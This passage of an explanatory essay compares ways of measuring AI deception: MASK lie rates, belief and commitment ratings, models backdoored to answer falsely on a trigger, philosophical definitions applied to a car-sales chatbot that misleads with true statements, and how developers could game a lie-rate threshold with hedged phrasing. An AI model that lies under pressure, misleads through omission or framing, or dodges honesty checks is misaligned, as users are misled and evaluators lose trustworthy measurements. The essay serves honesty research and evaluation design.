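Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least, but it had accurate beliefs about only 23% of the propositions. MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so Llama scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, even though Claude gave honest answers more than three times as often. If we count only clear answers, Claude scores higher than Llama.

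The same problem affects the finding that larger models are less honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of −0.60 with the honesty score and 0.87 with accuracy. But small models often have no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the items on which a model had no belief, the correlation with honesty weakened, and on the ten-run measure it disappeared. These results still support their main conclusion that making models larger does not make them honest.

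Telling a small Llama 2 model to be honest and truthful raised its honesty score by 12.2%, but a similar instruction made almost no difference to how much the house sellers misled their buyers.

All the models in the table came out in early 2025 or before. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) gave 334 MASK items to three newer models. With no instruction to say anything false, Qwen3-32B gave deceptive answers 27% of the time, GLM-4.7-Flash 22% and GPT-OSS-20B 8%. These lower rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they cover only two of MASK's six kinds of item and come from a different test. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning as well as its answer, and flagged the answer if it found an attempt to mislead someone.

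### Belief and commitment

Asad and colleagues also collected two ratings from the model alongside each yes-or-no flag. The model rated how likely its answer was to be true, which they call belief, and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, which they call commitment. They converted both ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and subtracted belief from commitment. The difference closely resembles Jung's measure of lying.

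When Qwen and GLM had not been asked for false answers, they reported more commitment than belief for their flagged answers, with average gaps between 0.03 and 0.31. For unflagged answers, average belief was always higher than average commitment. The researchers then asked Qwen for false answers to a set of ethical dilemmas. Its average commitment was 0.44 when they told it to make the answer seem honest, and 0.85 when they told it to report as much confidence as it could justify. Belief stayed below 0.08 in both cases. Qwen may have raised its commitment only because of the instruction, but its reported belief did not rise too.

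Commitment may matter more to readers. Volunteers who couldn't see the ratings compared pairs of flagged answers to the same prompt and said which they would be more likely to follow. They chose the answer with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. Those answers may also have been better written, so commitment may not be what persuaded them.

Low belief was a better sign of deception than low commitment. If we pick one flagged and one unflagged Qwen answer to a MASK item, the flagged one has the lower belief about 86% of the time and the lower commitment about 72% of the time. Low belief was also a better sign than Jung's gap, for both Qwen and GLM. This is not surprising, because the gap can be the same for an answer the model treats as almost certainly false and one it treats as probably true. The result fits Marsili's view that a speaker's insincerity depends on how unlikely he thinks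 his statement is.

The abstract reports detection scores as high as 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That figure is based on pooled answers from models told to lie and models told to be correct, so it may partly measure how well the ratings distinguish the two instructions.

The method failed with some models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a woman's name. Two of them gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues tested for belief in the same conversation and found a false one, which would make the answer a mistake. MASK might lead to the opposite conclusion because it tests for belief in a separate conversation, where there would be no trigger. The models would then express a true belief, and the triggered answer would count as a lie. Like Celia, who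 took Paro for a seal only in the mornings, these models may have no single belief for the test to find.

### Three definitions and one true answer

MASK covers only explicit falsehoods. Suppose that Iris asks a car maker's chatbot whether its car is safer than a rival's, and it replies that the car won a safety award last year. This is true, but the chatbot leaves out that the rival's car won an award from a more credible organisation. Iris's credence that the maker's car is safer rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and she buys the car. In fact the rival's car is safer. MASK would probably label the reply evasive, because winning an award doesn't settle which car is safer. Iris's case adapts an example from Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024).

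Definitions of deception that go beyond false statements give other verdicts. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the formal conditions that Ward and colleagues developed. A speaker deceives a hearer about a claim if all of these are true:

1. The speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision.
2. The hearer believes the claim, and the claim is false.
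3. The speaker does not believe the claim.

On this account, someone believes a claim if she acts as she would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. Iris meets this condition if she would have bought the rival's car had she known the facts. The chatbot intended her purchase if it would have been willing to give a fuller answer had she been certain to buy anyway. If it also recommends the rival's car whenever it has nothing to sell, it doesn't believe its maker's car is safer, and so it has deceived Iris with a true statement.

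If Iris had stayed at 0.7 but gone to read crash-test reports, she would not have believed the claim, and the test would have found no deception. This view sets a threshold for deception based on the hearer's choices. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate it with a war game in which a defender is strong nine times in ten. A weak defender would rather retreat, but it stands its ground because the attacker strikes only defenders who retreat. Since weak and strong defenders behave alike, the attacker learns nothing from watching them, and its credence that the defender is strong stays at 0.9. The attacker still counts as deceived whenever the defender is weak, because it holds back as it would from a strong one. A measure based on how far the attacker's credence moved would show no deception.

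Park, Goldstein and colleagues do not require intention in their 2023 survey, also called *AI Deception*. They count a system's behaviour as deceptive if it systematically gives people false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than telling the truth. One reply to Iris is not enough to show this. But if the maker trained the chatbot to raise sales, and customers who hear about the award regularly form false beliefs, its behaviour counts as deceptive. In one of the survey's examples, AI players who had killed someone in a murder game made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." The remarks were not false, but they made the killers harder to identify. The definition does not specify how many customers a chatbot must mislead, or how thoroughly, for the effect to be systematic.

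Tarsney defines deception by its effect on the listener, whatever the speaker's state of mind. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been shown all the publicly available information that bears on the question and has had enough time to think. Suppose Iris would then settle on a credence of 0.2. The chatbot's reply raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is deceptive, and the added distance of 0.2 measures how deceptive it is.

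| Standard | What it compares | Verdict on the reply to Iris |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | The model's statement with its own neutral answers | Evasive |
| Ward and colleagues | What speaker and hearer believe, judged by how they act | Deceptive, if the chatbot meant to cause the purchase and did not believe the claim |
| Park and colleagues | The beliefs a system regularly produces with the truth | Deceptive, if it is part of a pattern |
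| Tarsney | The hearer's credence with the one she would reach on reflection | Deceptive, by 0.2 |

Tarsney avoids comparing Iris's belief with the truth because somebody would have to decide what the truth is. He worries about AI systems that steer people towards approved beliefs, for instance by concealing evidence of vaccine side effects so that people rightly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. Oddly, though, his standard would still count the reply as deceptive if the published safety tests were wrong and the maker's car really was the safer one, even though the reply would have left Iris closer to the truth.

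Applying Tarsney's standard to a single model would also take thousands of hours of human work, by his estimate. Researchers would have to record what people believe before and after reading the model's answers, then what they believe after proper research. He proposes instead that other AI systems add missing context to AI-generated statements, such as a note about the rival's award.

### What the benchmarks leave out

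Few existing tests would catch the car maker's chatbot. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks and sorts them by the way a model might mislead people. All 50 test for fabrication (producing false content), and nine test for omission. Only three touch on "pragmatic distortion", the paper's term for misleading people through the framing or emphasis of true statements, and none focuses on it.

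The reason is partly practical. Researchers testing for omission must decide what the model should have said, and those testing for distortion must judge what a reader would infer. So even a speaker-based test of misleading truths needs some account of the listener.

Shi and colleagues also treat deception as a matter of degree, but they grade it by its cause. A chatbot might say that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because it lacks accurate information, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because a hopeful user will keep chatting. The researchers place such cases on a continuum from "behavioral" deception, a side effect of training, to "strategic" deception, which serves an objective. A reader who believes the claim is harmed equally in each case.

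Their continuum includes hallucinations, such as citations that a model invents without purpose. *AI Deception*, the 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues, separates hallucination from deception, and the monitor that Asad and colleagues used does not flag ordinary errors. An invented citation could therefore count toward a model's deception rate in one study but not in another.

### The case for yes-or-no labels

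Labels are easier to audit than scores on a scale. Anyone can reread the press release and decide whether it claims that the poverty rate was below 5%, which is how Ren and colleagues could compare their automatic labels with human ones. Nobody can check a belief misalignment score of 0.42 this way. Labels can also be fairer for comparing models. Two companies that use the same test items and judge can compare how often their models lied, but a belief rating of 0.3 from one model may not mean the same as 0.3 from another.

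Some decisions also have only two possible outcomes, such as whether a company releases a model. Sahbane and colleagues give an example from training, a method they call shielding. Before an agent adopts a new policy, a program checks every possible situation in the game and rejects the policy if the agent would deceive anyone in any of them. The program must accept or reject each policy, so it can't use a verdict of "slightly deceptive". In two small games, this method produced agents that did as well as honest agents could.

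A decision about a model can use a single cut-off at the end, without first sorting every answer into lies and non-lies. For example, a company could measure how far its model's answers move readers away from the truth, and refuse to release the model if the average shift is above 0.1.

Sorting early also gives developers an easy way to improve their results. If a regulator allowed a lie rate of up to 25% on MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail with 26.6%. It would pass if its developer trained it to replace one lie in ten with a sentence beginning "some people say", though readers might be misled almost as badly as before.

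Publishing the shares of honest and evasive answers next to the lie rate, as Ren and colleagues do, makes this harder to hide. Developers could also publish the evidence behind each label, including the five neutral answers and how many runs out of ten contained a lie. An auditor who thought requiring five matching answers was too strict could then accept four and recount the lies.
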